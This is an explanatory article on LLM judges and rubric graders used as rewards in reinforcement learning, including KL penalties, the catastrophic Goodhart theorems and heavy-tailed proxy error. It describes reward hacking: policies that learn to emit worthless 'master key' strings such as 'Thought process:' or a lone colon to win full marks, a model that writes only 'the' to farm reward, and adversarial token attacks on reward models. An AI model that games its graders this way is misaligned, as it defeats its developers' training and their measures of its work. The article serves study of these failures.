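# LLM judges and rubric graders as exploitable rewards in agentic training, and whether their errors are heavy-tailed

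## What is a model-based grader, and how does its judgment become a reward?

A model-based grader is a language model that reads another model's work and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use such graders to compare models on benchmarks, filter data, and provide rewards in reinforcement learning, where the score determines which behaviour a model learns to repeat. Accuracy matters most in reinforcement learning, because a grading mistake there rewards whatever behaviour caused it and makes that behaviour more frequent.

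### One agent, one task

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the model is an agent, a single attempt can take many steps. The agent may search the web, run code or fill in forms before it delivers anything.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an open eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions with long, cited reports. At each step the model takes one of four actions: think, call a search tool, write the answer, or attach a citation to a claim in the answer. Search results become part of the text the model reads at the next step, and the loop ends when the model has written its answer.

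The *policy* is the model under training. Formally, it is a probability distribution over what to write next, given everything written and retrieved so far. The *base policy* is the same model before this training began. DR Tulu's base policy could already plan, search and cite to some extent, because the team had first fine-tuned it on trajectories from a stronger model. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls, search results and final report.

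At the end, the trajectory receives a *reward*, which is a number. The developers want a report that is accurate, complete and useful to whoever asked for it. This is the *true objective*, and nobody can compute it, so training maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for it. The difference between the two is the *proxy error*. Structured grading does not remove this error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained on a list of criteria learns to pass those criteria under whatever judging procedure the training run uses. An *exploit* is an output that earns reward without having the quality the reward is meant to measure.

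### Unit tests and judges

For some work the proxy can be an ordinary program. A *unit test* runs the submitted code and returns pass or fail. The Intern-S2-Preview Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory rewards software agents this way in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). The tests stay hidden until the agent has stopped, and the agent gets no reward unless it both fixes the target bug and leaves the rest of the program working. Such tasks are plentiful. SWE-smith, one public collection the team used, has 59,136 of them.

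A unit test can be a poor proxy because it may check too little. But its result depends on what the code does when it runs, so a confident comment at the top of the file doesn't affect the result.

No program of this kind exists for a literature survey, or for most errands that involve other people. A booking can have valid entries in every field of the form and still be for a trip the traveller would never have chosen. For these tasks developers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads an output or a trajectory and returns a verdict or score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context that may hold instructions, criteria and worked examples. The judge can assess one sample on its own (absolute assessment), compare two, or rank more than two. Absolute assessment suits reinforcement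 learning best because every attempt needs its own reward. In practice the judge writes text, and software extracts a number from it.

That arrangement lets the policy influence the judge in a way that it could not influence a compiler. Part of the judge's input is text that the policy wrote, and any feature of that text can change the verdict, whether or not it bears on quality.

Developers accept a model's judgment as a reward mostly because they lack alternatives. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) contrasts fields that have a strong external check (formal theorem proving is the purest case) with fields where a model's own judgment often remains the main signal. It also cites a 2023 warning from the ChemCrow chemistry agent project, which found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated them itself. Judges have improved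 a great deal since GPT-4, but they may not have improved faster than the policies they grade.

Humans could grade the responses instead, but training produces too many for them to check. The medical training set of Mahmoud and colleagues has 12,519 prompts, and the policy goes through it five times. If the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt on every pass (an assumed figure), humans would have to grade about half a million responses, each with its own list of criteria.

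Large developers train on judge scores too. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a web-research agent trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known answer and others came with grading criteria, and a model that reasons step by step graded both. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes training for a wide range of agent tasks, in which a router sends each trajectory to a rule-based check, a judge with criteria, or both. Training runs often combine rule-based checks and judges.

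### From a judgment to a number

The simplest judgment is a yes or no, which becomes 1 or 0. *AgentOmnia* converts all its rewards to this form, including those that start as a list of criteria. A point scale keeps more detail. The judge in DR Tulu returns 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and the one in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), a method for agents with large sets of tools, returns any value from 0 to 1. Finer scales are harder to define, since someone has to say what separates a 6 from a 7. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call yes/no checklists coarse but easy to combine. They see written descriptions of several levels as a middle ground between discriminative power (telling close answers apart) and calibration (giving scores that match the actual quality).

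The list of criteria is a *rubric*, and an LLM judge that works through one is a *rubric grader*. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge gives it a score sₖ. The usual reward is the weighted average:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Suppose the rubric for a report on a new drug has three yes/no criteria: the report states the main trial's result correctly (weight 5), names the known side effects (weight 3), and says who paid for the trial (weight 2). A report that meets only the first and third criteria should score (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits it with naming the side effects, perhaps because it has a section titled "Side effects", it scores a perfect 1.0 despite a serious gap.

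The reward in this example is less continuous than it looks. It is a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts, and this rubric can produce only seven values: 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. Longer rubrics can produce more values in between, but the score stays between 0 and 1 however badly the judge errs.

Penalties complicate this slightly, because some rubrics give negative weights to things a report should avoid. Shao and colleagues subtract the penalty and divide by the positive weights alone, so a bad enough report can fall below zero. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward so that avoiding the fault earns points, which keeps it between 0 and 1 but has an odd consequence. Add a fault of weight −2 to the drug rubric, and an empty page now scores 2/12, or about 0.17, for a fault it had no chance to commit. (The rubrics in their experiments have only positive weights, so the case does not arise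 there.)

The vaguer a criterion is, the more the reward depends on the judge's interpretation. Shao and colleagues distinguish specific criteria, which name what must appear, such as two particular benchmarks, from criteria that ask only for a discussion of benchmarks. When a language model wrote the rubric from memory, 22% of its criteria were specific, compared with 56% when it could search the web first.

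Few systems use the rubric score alone. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training report-writing agents, gives it half the weight and splits the rest between format (0.2), citation quality (0.2) and sufficient searching (0.1). With these weights, the mistaken credit in the drug example would add 0.15 to the reward instead of 0.3. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains small agents on synthetic tool-use tasks, averages the share of subgoals completed with the share of required exchanges with the user, then sets the reward to zero if the agent did something forbidden. In the trip-booking example, completing three of four subgoals and every required exchange would give (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. If the rubric forbids paying without the traveller's approval, doing so would reduce the reward to zero.

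Systems also differ in what the judge reads. In DR Tulu, the rubric score depends only on the final answer. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, the judge scores the whole trajectory on criteria such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and whether the tool outputs support its claims.

Individual steps can also receive scores. Shan and Shao describe methods that score each step of a reasoning trace, which shows where the policy went wrong but assumes that the trace divides into meaningful steps. *Intern-S2-Preview* is more cautious and lets hidden tests alone decide whether a session succeeded, while a separate annotator marks messages with clear-cut errors, such as an invalid tool name or a repeated call. Those marks can cancel or reverse the credit that a message would otherwise share in a successful session, but they never make the judgment of a failed session more lenient.

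### What the number does to the policy

A reward changes nothing until an algorithm turns it into an update. The one behind DR Tulu, *DEEPRUBRIC* and the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and the algorithm compares each response with its siblings. The result is the *group-normalised advantage*:

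advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For an agent, the advantage typically applies to everything the policy wrote during the task. *Intern-S2-Preview*, for instance, gives every message in a session the same advantage and excludes the tools' output from the update.

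Suppose the group has eight responses and the grader gives each a 0 or 1. If only one earns a 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so that response gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5. If five earn a 1, each of those five gets about 0.7. The table gives values for several cases. These values use the sample standard deviation; using the population standard deviation would make them about 7% larger.

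| Rewarded responses out of 8 | Advantage of a rewarded response | Advantage of an unrewarded response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so the size of an update depends on how rare a score is within its group and hardly at all on how large the reward is. If seven reports score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.75, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A reward of a million against seven zeros would also give 2.47, because no advantage in a group of n can exceed (n − 1)/√n. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

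Some variants of GRPO lack this property. For its reasoning tasks, *Intern-S2-Preview* calculates a response's initial advantage by subtracting the average reward of the *other* responses from its reward, without dividing the result. The report that scored 0.75 against 0.70 would start with an advantage of 0.05, while a single success among seven failures would start with an advantage of 1.

Many training runs also include a *KL penalty*. Shan and Shao give the typical objective as the expected reward minus a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the base policy. The divergence is the average logarithm, in units called nats, of how many times more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the base policy does. If the policy made all its outputs ten times more probable, the divergence would be about 2.3 nats. The penalty is meant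 to limit how far the policy can move toward outputs that the grader misjudges, but whether it does so depends on how the proxy error is distributed.

A grader's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong or empty answers of a given kind that it accepts. The kind matters because a judge may reject nearly all ordinary wrong answers but accept nearly all wrong answers of one unusual kind, and an average over both would hide that weakness.

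Published error figures often don't show what share of unmet criteria a judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap judge, disagreed with the panel on about a quarter of criteria. In 19.8% of all judgments it accepted a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 4.4% it rejected one that the panel accepted. The 19.8% is a share of all judgments, including those on criteria that the response met. If the panel had rejected half the criteria (an assumed figure), the judge would have accepted about 40% of the unmet ones.

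Even a much lower rate can matter because the algorithm compares attempts within a group. If a task is so hard that all eight attempts fail, and a yes/no judge accepts 2% of such failures, about 15% of groups will contain at least one false positive, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. Those groups will nearly always contain exactly one, which will receive an advantage of 2.5, the largest the algorithm can give.

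## When does a KL penalty fail to protect the true objective?

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the trained policy close to the base policy, where they hope the proxy reward is fairly accurate and leaves little error to exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for some kinds of proxy error, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the base policy and earn arbitrarily high proxy reward, yet do no better at the task than before training.

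Their setting was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a *reward model*. This is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to output a single number for a piece of text. Unlike a rubric score, that number usually has no fixed upper limit.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

Write U for the proxy reward of an output, V for its true value and X for the proxy error, so that U = V + X. If the penalty costs β per nat, the policy with the highest penalised reward has a closed form, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give for a single prompt:

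new probability of an output = base probability × exp(U / β) / Z

Z is the sum of base probability × exp(U / β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time, with reward 1, and a strange answer 0.1% of the time, with reward 3. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the strange answer by exp(2/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is about 55, and the strange answer appears 5% of the time. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 22,000, and the strange answer appears 96% of the time.

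The formula is the same whether the extra reward comes from quality or from error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, both multiply an output's probability in the same way. An appendix gives a two-point example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

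The formula also fails if Z is infinite. Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the base policy's outputs, and it is infinite at every β if extreme rewards are common enough. In that case no policy is best, because for any policy another scores higher even after the penalty is subtracted.

### Heavy and light tails

The *tail function* of a random quantity X is the probability P(X > x) that it exceeds x. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: X is *heavy-tailed* if

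e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy ones.

With an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e^(−x), values above 20 are about 22,000 times rarer than values above 10. With a power-law tail, P(X > x) = x^(−2), they are only four times rarer, and values above 20 million are also four times rarer than values above 10 million.

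### How a policy can gain a lot and pay almost nothing

By Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as desired and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as desired.

The proof constructs a new distribution by raising the probability of exceeding a distant threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, without changing the shape of the distribution on either side of t. The mean rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the outcomes now lies above t. For large t, the KL divergence from the original distribution P is at most about (c/t) × (−ln P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, −ln P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, it grows exactly as fast as t, and the divergence approaches c.

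Under the power law x^(−2), the original probability of exceeding 10,000 is one in a hundred million. With c = 10, the policy raises this to 0.001, a factor of 100,000, whose natural logarithm is 11.5. Only a thousandth of the policy's outputs exceed 10,000, so they contribute 0.0115 nats to the KL divergence. Every other output becomes slightly rarer, which subtracts about 0.001 and leaves a KL divergence of about 0.0105 nats. The mean rises by at least 10, and in fact by about 20, because values above 10,000 average 20,000 under this law. Under the exponential tail, the same change in probability produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

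| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | Cost with tail x^(−2), in nats | Cost with tail e^(−x), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Larger gains require hardly any more KL divergence. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of 100 million, the mean under the power law rises by about 2,000 at a KL divergence of 0.00024 nats.

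By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base distribution, limiting the KL divergence also limits its mean, and as the divergence goes to zero, the mean approaches its value under that distribution. In the exponential example, no distribution within 0.01 nats of the original can raise the mean by more than about 0.15.

Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. It assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the return depends only on the final state. Plain text generation meets both assumptions because each action appends a token and the grader scores the finished text. The construction raises the probability of every text with a reward above t by one factor, lowers the rest by another, and derives the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution over texts. The average divergence per token cannot exceed the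 divergence over whole texts, so it also stays small. An agent whose search tool returns unpredictable results does not meet the first assumption. Its policy can make a query more likely but cannot control which results come back, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

We can now apply Theorem 3 to the proxy reward and Theorem 2 to the true value. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the true value is light-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy close to zero. Because the divergence is close to zero, their average true value is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

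None of these three theorems requires the error to be independent of the true value, but it does matter that the true value is light-tailed. When a reader of an earlier online version asked what happens if the error and the true value are both heavy-tailed, one author replied that almost anything could happen, because KL divergence hardly restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity.

Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up no better than the base policy is not a disaster. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that a developer whose alignment training achieves nothing still has an unaligned model. The reply seems fair, but the name still suggests more harm than the theorem establishes.

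### Would training find such a policy?

The theorems show that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm might never reach them. They think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true value could grow too.

Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training runs that hold the KL divergence near a target by adjusting β. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its answers and the frequency and severity of its exploits. It can raise its proxy reward without moving further from the base policy by making its exploits more severe and reducing either their frequency or the quality of everything else. Once the proxy reward is very large, giving up quality lowers it much less than giving up exploits. The argument is informal, and they present this outcome as likely but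 not proved.

The first version claimed that the pathological policy could be impossible to tell from the base policy, since it behaves normally nearly all the time. In the online discussion, a commenter objected that an algorithm has to sample an extreme trajectory before it can reinforce it, and that a reward large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be easy to spot as an outlier. The team changed "impossible" to "difficult" and said that its main concern was future training methods whose reward records people cannot inspect. The objection is strong for exploits as rare as the one in the worked calculation above, where the base policy would need about a hundred million samples to exceed 10,000 even once.

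A small experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a heavy-tailed error when the error is easy to reach. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model's score stood in for the true value, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers had planted the error themselves, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this outcome.

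### Light-tailed error, if it is independent of quality

**Theorem 4** describes the favourable case. Suppose X and V are both light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Then as β falls toward zero, the average true value of the penalised optimum grows without limit. (The formal statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it among the assumptions elsewhere in the paper.)

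In the closed form, the factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the true quality V, exp(X/β) has the same average at every value of V, so the distribution of V shifts just as it would if the reward contained no error. For example, suppose V and X are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At β = 1, the average of V rises by 4 and the average of X by 1, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. Halving β doubles both gains and quadruples the divergence. Some of the divergence comes from raising X, which doesn't improve the policy, but the policy still improves because V also rises.

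The last two theorems replace the penalty with a simpler model of optimisation, which keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. Both theorems require X and V to be independent.

**Theorem 5** covers heavy tails. It assumes that X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and that the tail of V is lighter than that of X by a sufficient margin. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises, the average of V among the surviving outputs falls back to its average among all outputs.

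The proof groups the outputs that pass the threshold by their value of V. Very negative values are unlikely because they need an even larger error X to compensate. A moderately large V together with a moderately large X is also unlikely, because a single extreme draw is a more probable way to reach the same total. V is unlikely to be near the threshold because its tail is lighter than that of X. That leaves ordinary values of V, and across that range the tail of X is so flat that selection hardly favours the better outputs.

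Theorem 6 covers errors with tails lighter than any exponential, such as normal errors. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average among the survivors grows without limit.

Exponential error falls between these two theorems. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses it for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above a certain score, the correlation between proxy and true value is exactly zero, so stricter selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, the correlation among top scorers can become negative. By their rough rule for how far selection can safely go, if the overall correlation between proxy and true value is 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would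 require a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues simulated selection of this kind by drawing N pairs of V and X and keeping the pair with the highest sum, with N rising from 1 to 65,536. Where X had a finite standard deviation, V's was twice as large. With normal error, the winning pair's V kept rising as N grew. With lognormal or Student t error (the latter has power-law tails), it rose at first and then declined. In five of these six cases, the decline began at an N between 100 and 1,000. With error from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably raised V. Because V can rise before it falls, a proxy with heavy-tailed error can look perfectly good under mild optimisation.

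### Error that depends on quality

The independence assumption is convenient but probably false. A commenter on the early version gave an example relevant to judges. An expert who reads a research proposal usually forms a sound opinion of it, but if the proposal is full of skilled manipulation, the usual relationship between opinion and quality no longer holds, and independent random noise is a poor model of the expert's error. Kwa and colleagues agree that the assumption seems not to hold in practice, and add that the obvious ways to weaken it make their positive results false.

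In the paper's counterexample, quality V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for a high proxy reward does not produce high quality. Very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, because such errors are far more probable than equally extreme values of V. The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0. Working it through gives 1, the upper end of the range where errors occur, but the conclusion still holds because average quality stops improving while the proxy reward rises without limit.

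Dependence may also explain why true performance eventually declined when Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised harder against small reward models in 2023. If reward models have light-tailed error, independence should have prevented that decline. Kwa and colleagues think the error was not independent, because outputs with a large positive error may have features that people dislike. They also allow that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models in the 2023 experiments had heavy-tailed error.

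Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in the later paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the true value and the error are independent, and treat them as jointly normal with any covariance. In the case they call benign, the true value has the larger variance, and selecting for the proxy still raises the true value without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and true value fades to zero among top scorers.

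The condition on the variances matters because selecting for a higher proxy reward can lower the true value even when no distribution is heavy-tailed. In their formula, each extra point on the selection threshold eventually changes the average true value by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error is large and tends to be high where quality is low. Each extra point then eventually lowers the average true value by 0.25.

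When the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true value, the outcome can be worse than catastrophic Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a setting in which the true value goes to minus infinity because extreme errors are most common among the worst outputs, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality.

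### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Nobody can compute the true value, so Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of the reward instead of the error. They reason that if the reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, although a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true value could in principle cancel.

The tests used two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had written from random openings, which is a more realistic test because a chat model is a plausible base policy.

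They judged the tails with probability plots, which plot the sorted scores against the values that a normal or exponential distribution would produce. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest scores exceed the logarithm of a cutoff score. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should level off as the cutoff rises.

Pythia's scores on random tokens looked normally distributed. Starling's scores on Llama's texts also looked roughly normal, the exponential plot curved toward a light tail, and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed around 0.20 for the highest scores. By the usual convention, a stable estimate of 0.20 would mean a power law with exponent 5, so these scores could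 be heavy-tailed. However, random tokens are an unrealistic base policy, and Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts.

Sampling n outputs rarely turns up one whose probability is far below 1/n. The team therefore also searched for high-reward inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which swaps tokens step by step and was designed to find text that breaks a model's safeguards. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, and Llama's log-probability of generating it was about −1,340.

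If a policy behaved like Llama 99% of the time and produced this sequence the other 1%, its KL divergence would be 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or about 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by about 0.026. (The 0.026 requires an average base reward of −0.33; the paper's formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The exploit uses about 520 nats per point of reward. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the best 1 in roughly 600,000 of Llama's own outputs, which would raise the average reward far more. Catastrophic Goodhart requires outputs whose reward is enormous relative to their improbability, and this search found nothing close to that.

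Kwa and colleagues conclude that their measurements are consistent with light tails, but they had searched only a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They think future sources of reward may well have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common elsewhere.

A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues argue that a distribution is still heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to those values.

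If no output can earn more than 1, moving a thousandth of the probability gains at most about 0.001, so the construction behind Theorem 1 fails. A bounded reward therefore prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues say. The limit has to apply to each output. Limiting only the contribution of the *average* reward makes things worse, because once the average is high enough, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence to zero, which returns its true value to the base level. Bounds can also remove useful incentives when the stakes themselves are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

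A bound on the reward also doesn't rule out ordinary exploitation. In the two-answer example near the start of this section, no reward exceeded 3, but the strange answer made up over 96% of outputs once the penalty was weak enough. If that answer's extra reward was entirely error, the KL penalty failed even though the error had no heavy tail.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues also reported that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers and exaggerates the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. With the stretched rewards, the proxy reward kept rising while the stronger model's score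 rose and then collapsed. The two scores did not diverge this way with the original rewards. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL does, avoided the collapse.

In the other experiment, which did not stretch the rewards, a policy learned to attack an eight-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, with no requirement that they form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a fatter upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score of the decoded text rose and then fell. This is limited evidence for the theory, because an exponential distribution also has a fatter tail than a normal one and is still light-tailed. The theorems also concern rewards under the base policy, while these rewards came from a policy that had already learned to attack. The experiment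 does show a limit of the earlier measurements, because a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on everything the base policy writes and still be very high on text that only an optimised policy would produce.

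## Why do single tokens and formatting tricks flip a judge's verdict?

An LLM judge can give full marks to text that no honest attempt would contain, and sometimes such text can be found without a search. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a lone colon can earn full marks, as can the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. They noticed the problem when a policy in training stopped answering questions and wrote little besides text like this, but their main experiments involve no training. In those, they gave judges fixed, worthless answers and counted how many the judges accepted.

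### Ten answers that contain nothing

The judge had a very easy grading task. Given a question, the correct reference answer and a response, it had to reply YES if the response's final answer matched the reference and NO otherwise. The prompt included an instruction to reply NO to anything unclear or incomplete.

Zhao and colleagues call their ten worthless responses *master keys*. Four are a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six are phrases that usually introduce a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems), AIME (a hard competition for school students), and Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, which cover a wider range of subjects. No master key answers any question, so the share that a judge accepts is its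 false-positive rate.

The table gives these rates as percentages for the 6,000 questions of Multi-subject RLVR. LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 are open models from Meta and Alibaba, GPT-4o and o1 are from OpenAI, and Claude 4 Sonnet is from Anthropic.

| Judge | "Thought process:" | Average of the ten keys | Most successful key |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 51.4 | 70.5 |
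| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Claude 4 looks nearly immune on this benchmark, but not on others. It accepted "Thought process:" on 23.8% of MATH problems and 34.4% of AIME problems, and it accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems. GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of AIME problems, but it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on more than half of the problems in GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematical benchmarks. A judge's false-positive rate varies with the string and the kind of question, so a single rate means little without both.

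Other strings besides these ten can also fool a judge. Zhao and colleagues used a text-embedding model to search 1.5 million short sentences and words for close matches to three of the English keys. They tried six of the closest matches on GPT-4o, which accepted them on 26.3% of GSM8K problems on average. Small differences in wording mattered a lot. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" on 36.6% of those problems but "The solution" on only 7.6%.

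Standard tests of judge quality don't reveal these failures. On ordinary responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.90. Ordinary wrong answers contain a wrong number or claim, which both judges are good at spotting. We can learn almost nothing from such answers about how a judge treats an answer with no content.

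### Larger judges, more reasoning and more votes

Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. The smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with human ones (kappa 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Averaged over all keys and benchmarks, the 7-billion model accepted 12.6% of master keys and the 72-billion model accepted 66.8%.

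The paper recommends mid-sized judges on this basis, which seems too strong a conclusion from one model family. The larger of the two LLaMA3 judges is almost nine times the size of the smaller, but their averages are close (80.6% and 76.9%, respectively).

Another remedy is to let the judge reason before it answers and to ask it several times. The team tested the two only in combination, taking the majority verdict of five reasoned judgments. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average rate on Multi-subject RLVR fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, but on GSM8K it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B got worse on every benchmark, with its rate on GSM8K rising from 12.8% to 87.6%. The smaller LLaMA3 judge's rate on AIME fell from 82% to about 8%.

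The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't show which one caused the harm. To estimate the effect of voting alone, suppose a judge accepts a given string with probability 0.7 on each independent vote. A majority of five then accepts it 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.2, the majority accepts it only 6% of the time. Voting thus makes a judge more consistent, which helps only if the judge was already usually right about that string. Votes from one model are far from independent, especially at the team's low sampling temperature of 0.2, so voting probably changed the verdicts less than these figures imply.

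### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference with their own answer and mostly ignore the response. The team occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, against its instructions.

If this is the cause, removing the question from the judge's prompt should prevent the mistake. When the prompt contained only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of this mistake fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

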